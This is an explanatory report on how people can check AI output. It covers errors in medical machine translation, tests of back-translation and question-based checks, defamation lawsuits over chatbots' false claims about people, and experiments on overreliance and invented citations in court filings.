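| Take on an empty stomach | Tomar en ayunas | Take on an empty stomach | Take while fasting | There may be an error (wrong) |

In the first row, the translation dropped the word "not", and the back-translation showed the omission. In the second, the system left the English word "once" untranslated, and in Spanish it means "eleven". When translating back, the system replaced the odd sentence with the most likely wording for a medicine label, which happened to be the original. A good current model would rarely make this mistake, but any system that repairs odd sentences can hide an error this way. The third translation is correct, and a nurse who rejects it shows underreliance.

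Researchers have long known that back-translation can hide errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" was translated back perfectly. It also cites evidence that back-translation scores agree well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences, so the method is better for choosing a system than for checking a single note. In another study it cites, seeing a back-translation made 52 users more confident in their translations, but the translations were no better than before.

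Current models may hide fewer errors than older ones. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that models told to translate faithfully tended to reproduce awkward wording instead of correcting it, which supports asking for a literal version in step 2. Their round-trip scores also ranked six versions of three models in nearly the same order as users' ratings did, but that agreement doesn't show how often a back-translation exposes a wrong dose in one sentence.

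### Scores and questions

Automatic quality estimation checks a translation without translating it back. A separate model compares the translation with the original and predicts how a human would rate it, giving a score or marking words that may be wrong. A score doesn't show what is wrong, and marked Spanish words are little help to a user who can't read Spanish. Users can also ask another chatbot to judge the translation, but according to *M-GATE* (2026), language models judge translations inconsistently, most of all in languages with little training text, where users have the fewest other ways to check.

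Question-based checks are meant to show the user what an error would change. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a system that extracts the facts in the original sentence and writes questions about them. It then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. If the original gives "twice a day" and the back-translation gives "every two days", the user sees both answers side by side.

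In a simulation on medical texts, an accept-or-reject rule based on AskQE agreed with professional translators' judgments in about 76% of cases, compared with 60% to 69% for the other automatic methods. AskQE was poor at detecting changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". It also misses errors that back-translation hides. For the nurse's second instruction, a question about how often to take the medicine would get the answer "once a day" both times.

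In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested four aids for judging translations with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of which were safe to give to a neighbour. Participants judged whether each translation was safe, first without help and then with one of the four aids.

| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Right decisions the aid turned into wrong ones |
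|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions with paired answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Guessing would have been right half the time. The gap between questions and back-translation could be due to chance. Even with the questions, participants got almost a quarter of the decisions wrong. With every aid except the explanations, they were clearly better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones. They rated the explanations as helpful as the back-translations and questions, although the explanations misled them more often.

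Automatic signals can also help a bilingual expert decide what to read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. An expert who read only the 20% that back-translation marked as riskiest would have found 67% of the major errors. The researchers deliberately included many risky passages, so the method may do worse on ordinary text.

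### Physicians and discharge instructions

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that shows how two of these aids affect people who have to decide about a patient. The researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They took 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, which tell patients how to look after themselves at home, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. The researchers had chosen sentences likely to cause trouble, so the proportion judged inadequate is not Google Translate's usual error rate.

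Each physician decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with an aid. For 30 physicians, the aid was a verbal estimate of the translation's quality, such as that it kept most of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation. Mehandru and colleagues scored decisions by correctness and confidence together, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. Quality estimates raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6.

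Back-translation did better than quality estimates on the dangerous sentences. One sentence gave doses for two antibiotics, and its Chinese version could have done serious harm. With back-translation, 94% of physicians correctly withheld it, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality estimate. For a sentence about a drained knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The difference was partly due to errors in the estimates. Of nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, the system gave only two its lowest label and rated two as fully consistent with the original.

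Back-translation may have helped partly by making physicians more suspicious in general. Physicians who saw awkward back-translations withheld more bad translations than those who saw quality estimates, but did worse on good ones. For a sentence telling patients to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, only 31% of physicians decided correctly with back-translation and 23% with the quality estimate. Physicians also expressed more confidence in the quality estimates, even though these were worse for catching dangerous errors.

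### Error rates in medical translation

Translation systems have improved since then, but unevenly across languages. Martos and colleagues divided 34 discharge instructions into 148 sections and had both a Microsoft translation system and professionals translate them. Other professional translators scored the translations without knowing which came from the machine. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could affect care.

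| Language | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The professionals also made errors, so a human translation is an imperfect ground truth. The Microsoft system was a specialised translator, which the hospital had preferred to a language model partly because its staff feared hallucinations.

Language models may do better. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested 2024 versions of three tools on Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Translators flagged potentially harmful errors from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none from ChatGPT-4. However, each tool produced only 12 translations, so the true share of ChatGPT-4 translations with such errors could be as high as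 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

The most favourable evidence covers newer models. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, by having them translate 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and back. It scored how closely the meaning of the result matched the original, from 0 to 1. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have little training text, scored 0.950 and 0.955, about the same as Spanish at 0.954. The scores barely changed when a different model translated the text back.

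But professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same measure, below Claude's 0.987, which suggests that the score partly reflects how easy a translation is to translate back. When the researchers compared the models' work directly with professional translations, the two less-resourced languages did score lower. No bilingual person checked the output, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that their measures could miss an invented dose or a "take" that should be "do not take". The study also used published leaflets, which are tidier than a doctor's hurried notes.

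### Courts and asylum claims

Evidence from legal settings consists mostly of individual cases, which show the consequences an error can have but not how often errors happen. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes a man arrested because software mistranslated a greeting as a threat. In another case, a court excluded evidence because machine translation had failed to convey a police officer's question. The author is an interpreter and has a professional interest in such stories.

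In an asylum claim, the applicant may be unable to read the English version of a document, and the judge may be unable to read the original. Each can find the version they read clear even when the two differ in meaning. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's note on a UK immigration tribunal decision, discusses a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated, how much weight such evidence deserves, and the need to check documents before filing them.

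*AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites a survey in which Polish legal practitioners highly trusted general machine translation and showed little awareness of its dangers. Many legal systems still require certified translators so that a named professional takes responsibility for the text. Certification gives someone who can read both languages a reason to look for errors, though some may still get through.

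### When the alternative is no translation

Hospitals that require checked translations often send patients home with instructions in English. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Professional translation commonly takes several days, according to Martos and colleagues, and most patients have left by then. US rules require human review of critical medical translations, but review can't protect patients who have already taken their medicine.

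The case for using machine translation is strong for Spanish. The machine's error rate per section was the same as the professionals', so waiting days for a professional translation would have brought little measurable gain in safety. However, 8 of the 34 complete Spanish instructions had a potentially harmful error in the machine version, compared with 4 in the professional version. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

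The same argument fails for the Somali translations in that study, where nine in ten sections contained an error that could affect care. A wrong translation can leave a patient worse off than no translation. Patients who can't understand a page of English know that they can't and may ask a relative or a pharmacist, but they have less reason to ask when the page is in readable Somali.

Whether to use an unchecked translation depends on the error rate for that language and kind of text, which a patient can't measure. A hospital can estimate it by having bilingual staff score a sample of translations, and repeat this when it changes systems. It can also print the English beside the translation so that a bilingual pharmacist can catch errors before the patient takes the medicine. For example, the pharmacist could see that "once a day" had been translated as "once al día", which means "eleven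 a day" in Spanish.

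## Factual claims about people

A claim about a person is usually short, written in a language the user reads, and about something that either happened or didn't. Some are very easy to check. If a chatbot gives the wrong birth date for a head of state, the user can find the right one on an official website in seconds, and the mistake does little harm. An accusation against a private person can be just as short, but a user who doesn't know that person may have nowhere to check it.

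Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office, asked ChatGPT who he was. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) quotes the answer in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. The answer described a man from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime, but he comes from Trondheim and has three sons. An acquaintance who checked the answer against what they already knew would have found several details right and might have believed the rest.

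### Why a simple fact can be hard to settle

A record helps a user check a claim about someone only if it concerns the right person. Two people can share a name, and a model can also link someone to events they only wrote about. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT described a journalist as a criminal after mixing him up with the court cases he had covered. A quick web search could have seemed to confirm the error, since the journalist's name would appear on many pages about crimes.

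Records also go out of date. James Keene, an author, pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, and his record no longer includes the conviction (Reason, *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*, 2026). A 1997 newspaper report would be right about the plea but misleading about his record today.

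Many facts about private people, such as why someone left a job or whether they have been ill, have no public source. Negative facts are even harder to check. Because no court keeps a list of people it has never convicted, a user who wanted to confirm that someone "was never convicted" would have to search the records of every court that might have tried them.

A search that finds nothing can still be good evidence against a claim if the event would have left traces. The answer about Holmen described a case that had shocked Norway and received wide press coverage, so a user who searched Norwegian newspapers and found no such case would have strong reason to reject the story. But if the answer had been that an employer once dismissed him for stealing, finding nothing would have been almost no evidence against it, because newspapers rarely report dismissals.

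### An employer asks about an applicant

Suppose a small firm in England wants to hire a bookkeeper. The owner asks a chatbot about one applicant, Daniel Hughes from Leeds, and gets a seven-sentence answer.

| Sentence in the answer | What would settle it | Who can see that | Cost to the employer | What Hughes could offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a qualified accountant | The professional body's list of members | Usually anyone | Minutes | His membership number |
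| He has an economics degree from Leeds | The university's records | The university, which normally needs his consent to confirm it | A form and a few days, perhaps a fee | His degree certificate |
| He was a director of a building firm that failed in 2019 | The public register of companies | Anyone | Minutes, if the employer knows his date of birth | His date of birth |
| His last employer dismissed him over missing cash | That employer's personnel file | The former employer | A phone call, which may confirm only his job title and dates | A resignation letter, if he kept it |
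| A court convicted him of fraud in 2016 | Court or police records | Hughes can request an official certificate, or the employer can with his consent | A fee and a wait of days | The certificate |
| He has had treatment for gambling | His medical records | Hughes and the people who treated him | No proper way to check | Nothing he should have to show |
| Colleagues find him difficult | No record | Nobody | Calls to colleagues, who may disagree | Names of people he has worked with |

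The owner can check the first three sentences fairly easily. If the first two are right, that isn't a reason to believe the other five, though it will make them seem more believable. The model may have taken Daniel Hughes's degree and qualification from a professional profile and the failed building firm from another man with the same name, then invented the rest.

Even the official certificate doesn't prove that Hughes has no convictions, because the basic version leaves out older convictions that are legally spent. But it does show the convictions that an employer can normally consider for a job like this one, which is what the owner needs to know.

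The easiest check is to ask Hughes, who could explain in a minute that he was born in a different year from the failed director. But the owner has other applicants and loses little by choosing one of them, even if Hughes misses out on the job because of the error. If the rejection email mentions only a strong field of candidates, he won't know there was a mistake to correct.

Accusations need more checking than a model's overall accuracy suggests, because serious accusations are true of few people. Suppose 10 in 1,000 applicants have a fraud conviction. Asked about all 1,000, a chatbot correctly reports 5 of the 10 convictions and wrongly reports convictions for 1% of the other 990 applicants, or about 10 people. It is right about roughly 985 applicants, yet about two-thirds of the convictions it reports are false.

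### How often models are wrong about people

The 1% in that example is invented, and published tests are little help in finding a real figure. A tester has to know the truth to score an answer, and the truth is easiest to establish for people with extensive public records. Models are also most accurate about these people, as they are about well-known academic papers, so an error rate measured on politicians and film stars will probably be too low for someone like Hughes.

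Broader tests show that web search doesn't remove the problem. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study which found that the AI summaries above Google's search results were regularly wrong and contained claims that the cited sources didn't support. The study covered answers in general, so it doesn't show how often the summaries are wrong about people.

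The right answer to a question about a private person is often "I don't know". Some newer models gave that answer much more often in OpenAI's 2025 comparison, but the questions had known answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether these models would decline when an employer asks if a private person has ever been in trouble.

### The person who didn't ask

People can go for months without learning that a chatbot is making false claims about them. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, found out after its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. Former customers explained that they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company.

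Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court. Wolf River has an unusual advantage because it can point to economic losses, which Reason (2026) considers a considerable strength. Customers who cancel a contract may explain why, but employers often don't give rejected applicants a reason.

It is also hard to find out who else has seen a false answer, because a chatbot's answer may appear only on one user's screen, whereas anyone can read an old newspaper article. This has become an issue in a suit that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, filed against Google in October 2025. The suit lists 22 outputs, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a shooting. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, but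 he later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal (2026).

Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce these statements and hadn't named anyone they had misled. Starbuck's complaint describes two people who asked him about false claims they had got from Google's AI, but doesn't name them. Its total of 2,843,917 users comes from the AI itself.

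In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026). At this stage, Delaware law requires only that a claim could possibly succeed, and the AI may have counted its users correctly. The count is still unverified, and a chatbot that makes up a criminal record can also make up a user count. Starbuck would need evidence such as Google's own usage records to confirm the number.

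### Are warnings enough?

Developers' main defence is that they warn users answers may be wrong. This defence succeeded in a case brought by Mark Walters, an American radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint and received a description of a nonexistent lawsuit, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. As Walters's lawyers write in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the invented suit accused him of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation.

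OpenAI pointed to its disclaimers and argued that output based on probabilities isn't a statement of fact. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company also described ChatGPT as a private drafting tool whose users are responsible for what they do with the text. Walters called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who repeats a story after admitting it may not be true (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025).

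The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) and Reason explain that the journalist had seen the warnings, had received made-up answers from ChatGPT before, and admitted that he didn't believe this one. AEI (2025), the website of an American think tank, defends the outcome because it gives developers a reason to warn users and reduce errors. It adds that the victim has a better chance of winning against a newspaper that prints a chatbot's false claim. That would put the duty to check on a professional who can do it. Hughes would have no newspaper to sue, because the owner of the firm publishes nothing.

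Keene's case tests the same defence on people who aren't expecting fiction. He alleges that in May and June 2025, Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence, in one instance for murdering three women. The description probably came from a mix-up with Hall. Most of the summaries appeared in response to the search "Jimmy Keene net worth". Each linked to a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the false claims.

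Google argued that its summaries carry a warning and that users could easily have checked the linked page. On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let most of the case proceed. He left the question of the warning for later because the two sides disagreed about whether one had appeared. Reason reports that he found many ordinary users would have no reason to doubt the summary and so wouldn't read the page. He also thought a link to a source suggests that no further research is necessary.

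A Munich court took a similar view in June 2026, in a case brought by two German publishers. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "scam" to a search for their names, and the resulting summary described them as known for dubious business practices. Google's AI had confused them with other companies, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. The court rejected the argument that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summary as a self-contained statement and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. Google planned to appeal, according to Connor's report for Deutsche Welle.

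The American rulings against Google in *Keene* and *Starbuck* decided only that the cases could continue, and in each the judge had to assume that the claimant's account was true. Both men may have to prove that Google knew its statements about them were false or recklessly ignored that possibility, which is the standard for public figures in US defamation law. OpenAI won *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, but the facts were unusually favourable to it.

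Still, Durkin's reasoning fits the job applicant better than the Georgia court's does. The journalist could compare ChatGPT's summary with other evidence about the lawsuit, but the employer would have no access to Hughes's personnel file, even after reading a warning under every answer. Google's argument about links also works best for people like Keene who, unlike most people, have a Wikipedia page.

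### Blocking, searching and correcting

Developers can stop a model from answering certain questions. In 2024, noyb complained that OpenAI's model had given a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date but could block certain prompts, according to heise online. Blocking prevents false answers about a person, but it can also withhold true ones, and the developer has to know which names to block.

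ChatGPT no longer repeats the murder story about Holmen, and noyb credits the addition of web search. But the false claims about Keene, Wolf River and the German publishers all appeared in Google's search products. A model that searches should be less likely to invent a life story from memory, but it can still attach a real record to the wrong person.

Complaints have had limited success. Google apologised to Keene after each of three complaints in 2025, but he alleges that it kept publishing false claims about him. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the new examples in the complaint he filed on 14 October 2026. According to one, a September summary said he received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he never faced a weapons charge.

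If the allegation is accurate, the newer error is harder to catch than the older one. A reader could disprove the life sentence by finding that Keene is free and producing television. But a reader who looks up the ten-year sentence will find that he received one for a drug crime, and may not notice that the record doesn't mention the weapons.

The German publishers had a similar experience. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that they sent Google a formal legal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still produced much the same answer. An AI system can write a new answer for each search, so removing one wording doesn't necessarily stop the same claim from reappearing in another.

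Holmen wants a more lasting correction. The GDPR, the EU data protection law that also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. In his complaint of 20 March 2025, he asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model so that answers about him are accurate, and he suggests a fine. In a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, one of noyb's lawyers argues that a small disclaimer can't excuse false information.

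Ireland's data protection authority has since taken the lead on the case. About 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed it as pending, with no update since June 2025.

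## Overreliance: why people skip checks they could make

People often skip checks that would take them only a minute. The host from the opening example could find the guest's thesis in a university catalogue but may read out the chatbot's version without looking. With a dinner to cook, the host may think a wrong title would cause only a moment's embarrassment, so checking doesn't seem worth the time. Or the title may look right, so the host doesn't realize it needs checking.

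If people skip checks to save effort, we would expect them to check more when checking gets easier or mistakes would harm them more. If they misjudge the need for a check, they may skip even an effortless one. Both can be true of the same person. In Lijo's formula for when a check is worthwhile, saving effort means weighing the effort of a check against the harm an error would do, while misjudging the need means starting from the wrong error rate.

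### Five maze experiments

In most earlier experiments, people accepted an AI's wrong answers about as often when it explained them as when it didn't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected this was because the explanations didn't make the answers much easier to check. If an AI explains its answer to a question about a short passage, for example, reading the explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage.

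The researchers used mazes so that they could vary the two kinds of effort separately. Each maze had four possible exits, only one correct, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

Some participants also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The route was therefore a certificate, since checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a large maze.

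| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10, 25 or 50 squares a side), with or without a highlighted route | Without a route, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones; the route clearly reduced it only in large mazes |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted or written route | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted route, in both medium and large mazes |
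| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How obvious the route made a mistake, in large mazes | When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion |
| 4 | 114 | Pay of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, in large mazes | Overreliance was lower at 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | The pay people would give up to see the route | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than a written one |

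Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted route to help in medium mazes too, but found no clear effect. The written route seemed no better than no route at all. A route therefore protected people from overreliance only when it was much easier to follow than the maze was to solve.

The perfect result in study 3 came from only 15 people. It also depended on a feature that real AI systems usually can't provide, because a system that can mark in blue where its route meets a wall has already detected the mistake. Still, the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

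Study 4 is the clearest evidence that people skip checks to save effort. A highlighted route might reduce overreliance because the same quick glance reveals more, but higher pay doesn't make a maze easier to see. Each participant did half the mazes at each pay rate, so the same people must have put in more effort when a right answer earned them more. Even so, highlighting the route had a larger estimated effect than raising pay fifty-fold.

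In study 5, participants chose repeatedly between receiving 100 credits and seeing only the AI's suggestion, or receiving fewer credits and also seeing its route. The offer changed after each choice until the two options were worth about the same to them. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one. The difference was only about 2 cents, but it shows that people value an easier check.

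These results are hard to explain if people simply trust whatever an AI tells them. However, the participants had practised with the AI before the test. It made mistakes in the practice mazes, and participants learned after each maze whether their own answer was right, so they had good reason to know that its suggestions needed checking. The host has had no such practice with thesis titles. The experiments show how people decide whether to make a check they know they may need, but not whether they recognise that need in ordinary use.

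### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't want to spend effort on a check can still say "I don't know", which takes no effort. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do so when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

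In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people with AI must therefore have missed questions they would have got right without it.

Participants were still more confident when they used AI. In one experiment, their average confidence rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the average rose from 37.7 without AI to 73.5 with it.

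Three of the experiments tested the effect of incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. Each table cell gives the result without money at stake, then with it.

| Study | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
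|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| 3, with reminders of the payments | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| 4, with automatic advice | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Money made people more careful with the AI. In the two studies where they could choose whether to ask for advice, they asked for it less often, and in all three studies they got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this.

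Saving effort does not easily explain these results, given the payments. In study 4, participants who saw the AI's advice with money at stake got 14% of the questions right, declined to answer 7% and got the other 79% wrong. They lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, though they could have lost nothing by leaving every box blank. Participants without AI lost less than 1 cent per question. Those with AI misjudged how likely their answers were to be right.

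Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but one of the six questions right, so trusting the advice was an understandable mistake for someone used to those models. The experiments therefore don't show how often AI advice misleads people in everyday use. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether anyone looked for the answers elsewhere.

### Who checks and who doesn't

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people agreed to install a browser extension that logged the websites they opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a web search for the question, so starting a check took one click.

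Most people either checked every answer or checked none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website (one that wasn't an AI tool) for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. People who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to open an ordinary website, and people who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to.

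These patterns suggest that people's beliefs about chatbots matter more than anything they notice in a particular answer. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after the six questions, and people who looked up the answers and found mistakes may have trusted chatbots less as a result. A right answer also earned only £0.10, so some of the 63 may have sensibly decided a search wasn't worth their time. Everyone also knew the extension was recording them, so people may check less often at home.

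Opening ordinary websites didn't predict more right answers either. The researchers had chosen questions whose online sources are easy to misread. One asked which country has the most forest per person, and many sources name French Guiana, which is a French territory, not a country. A quick search could therefore seem to confirm the chatbot's mistake.

Half the participants used a chatbot with a friendlier style that included emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other participants did, though both groups checked about as much. Emojis don't make an answer easier to check or a mistake less serious, so this effect fits misjudgment better than a deliberate choice to save effort.

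People learn from seeing an AI's mistakes, but perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

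If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as it did in the examples, and had bid what that chance was worth, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Their actual bids dropped by only 6 cents. Participants may have disliked the risk or doubted that they could write good instructions for the tool. That would explain low bids in general, but it would less easily explain why the error rate made so little difference.

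Anthis and colleagues had also expected people to lose more trust when the tool failed at simple diagrams. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So users may not treat a mistake on an easy task as a sign that they should check everything else.

The appearance of an output may also affect how closely people examine it. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used AI to classify what users did in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. About one in eight conversations produced a finished item such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In these, users were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format, but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

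One explanation is that polished work looks free of mistakes. But users may also have run the code or shown the document to a colleague, which the index would miss because it covers only the chat. Some finished work, such as a web page design, also contains few facts to check. The index is therefore weak evidence that people check finished work less.

People who skip a check lose a chance to discover that the AI was wrong, so they may go on overestimating its reliability. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated how overreliance might spread through a group. In each round, 400 simulated users each did a task themselves, accepted an AI answer unchecked, or checked one. When they could see others accepting answers unchecked, and this made doing the same more attractive, the model's measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other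 users' checks visible instead reversed the rise. The simulation uses no data about real people and assumes that users copy one another. It shows what could happen in an office where colleagues do this, but not how common such offices are.

### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers' failure to check for invented court citations is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort, because they can find out within minutes whether a case exists and may be penalised if it doesn't. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Such filings have continued even though the warning was widely reported and there are free tools for checking citations, which Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

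The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses invented citations that nobody noticed, as well as lawyers who skipped the check but whose filings happened to contain nothing invented, so it can't show how often people check.

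The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the drop, and doesn't consider the problem major. If he is right about the cause, the drop doesn't mean that lawyers are checking more.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks points out. Lawyers should know that a chatbot can invent a case and how to look one up, but these people may not, so a check may take them far longer than a few minutes.

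A Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how little even a well-informed lawyer may check. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the defendants told the court in January that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and false statements of the law. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

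The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. Brinsa notes that he chaired his firm's AI committee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. He almost certainly knew that AI makes mistakes, but he may have thought this brief was safe because he had used AI only to revise it. That can't explain the correction, because the other side had already told him what was wrong. Deleting quotation marks takes seconds, while checking each description against the court's decision requires reading the decision. The cases were real, so a quick search for their names would have found nothing wrong.

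Saving effort is a more plausible motive when a brief cites many cases. Suppose a lawyer needs three minutes to look up each of 20 citations and values an hour at $300. If the only risk is a $2,500 penalty, checking them all is worthwhile only if skipping the checks carries more than a 12% chance of that penalty. In another case, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs after finding fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. At $10,000, the threshold falls to 3%.

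A lawyer who is caught may also lose clients, the case and the court's trust. Most lawyers would probably spend an hour checking to avoid even a small chance of these losses, so those who skip the check probably think the chance is close to zero. Being caught once doesn't always change their minds. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who cited fake cases, then filed a corrected brief containing more of them.

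Scientists also let invented references through, although anyone can look up a title in seconds. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. A paper's co-authors, reviewers and editors can all look up its references, but each may assume that someone else has done so.

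### Easy checks that people don't make

People seem to skip checks both because they weigh the effort against the reward and because they misjudge which answers to trust. The maze experiments show that people check more when they know an AI makes mistakes and checking is easier or more rewarding. The film questions show that people can be confidently wrong about whether to trust an answer, even when the mistake costs them money.

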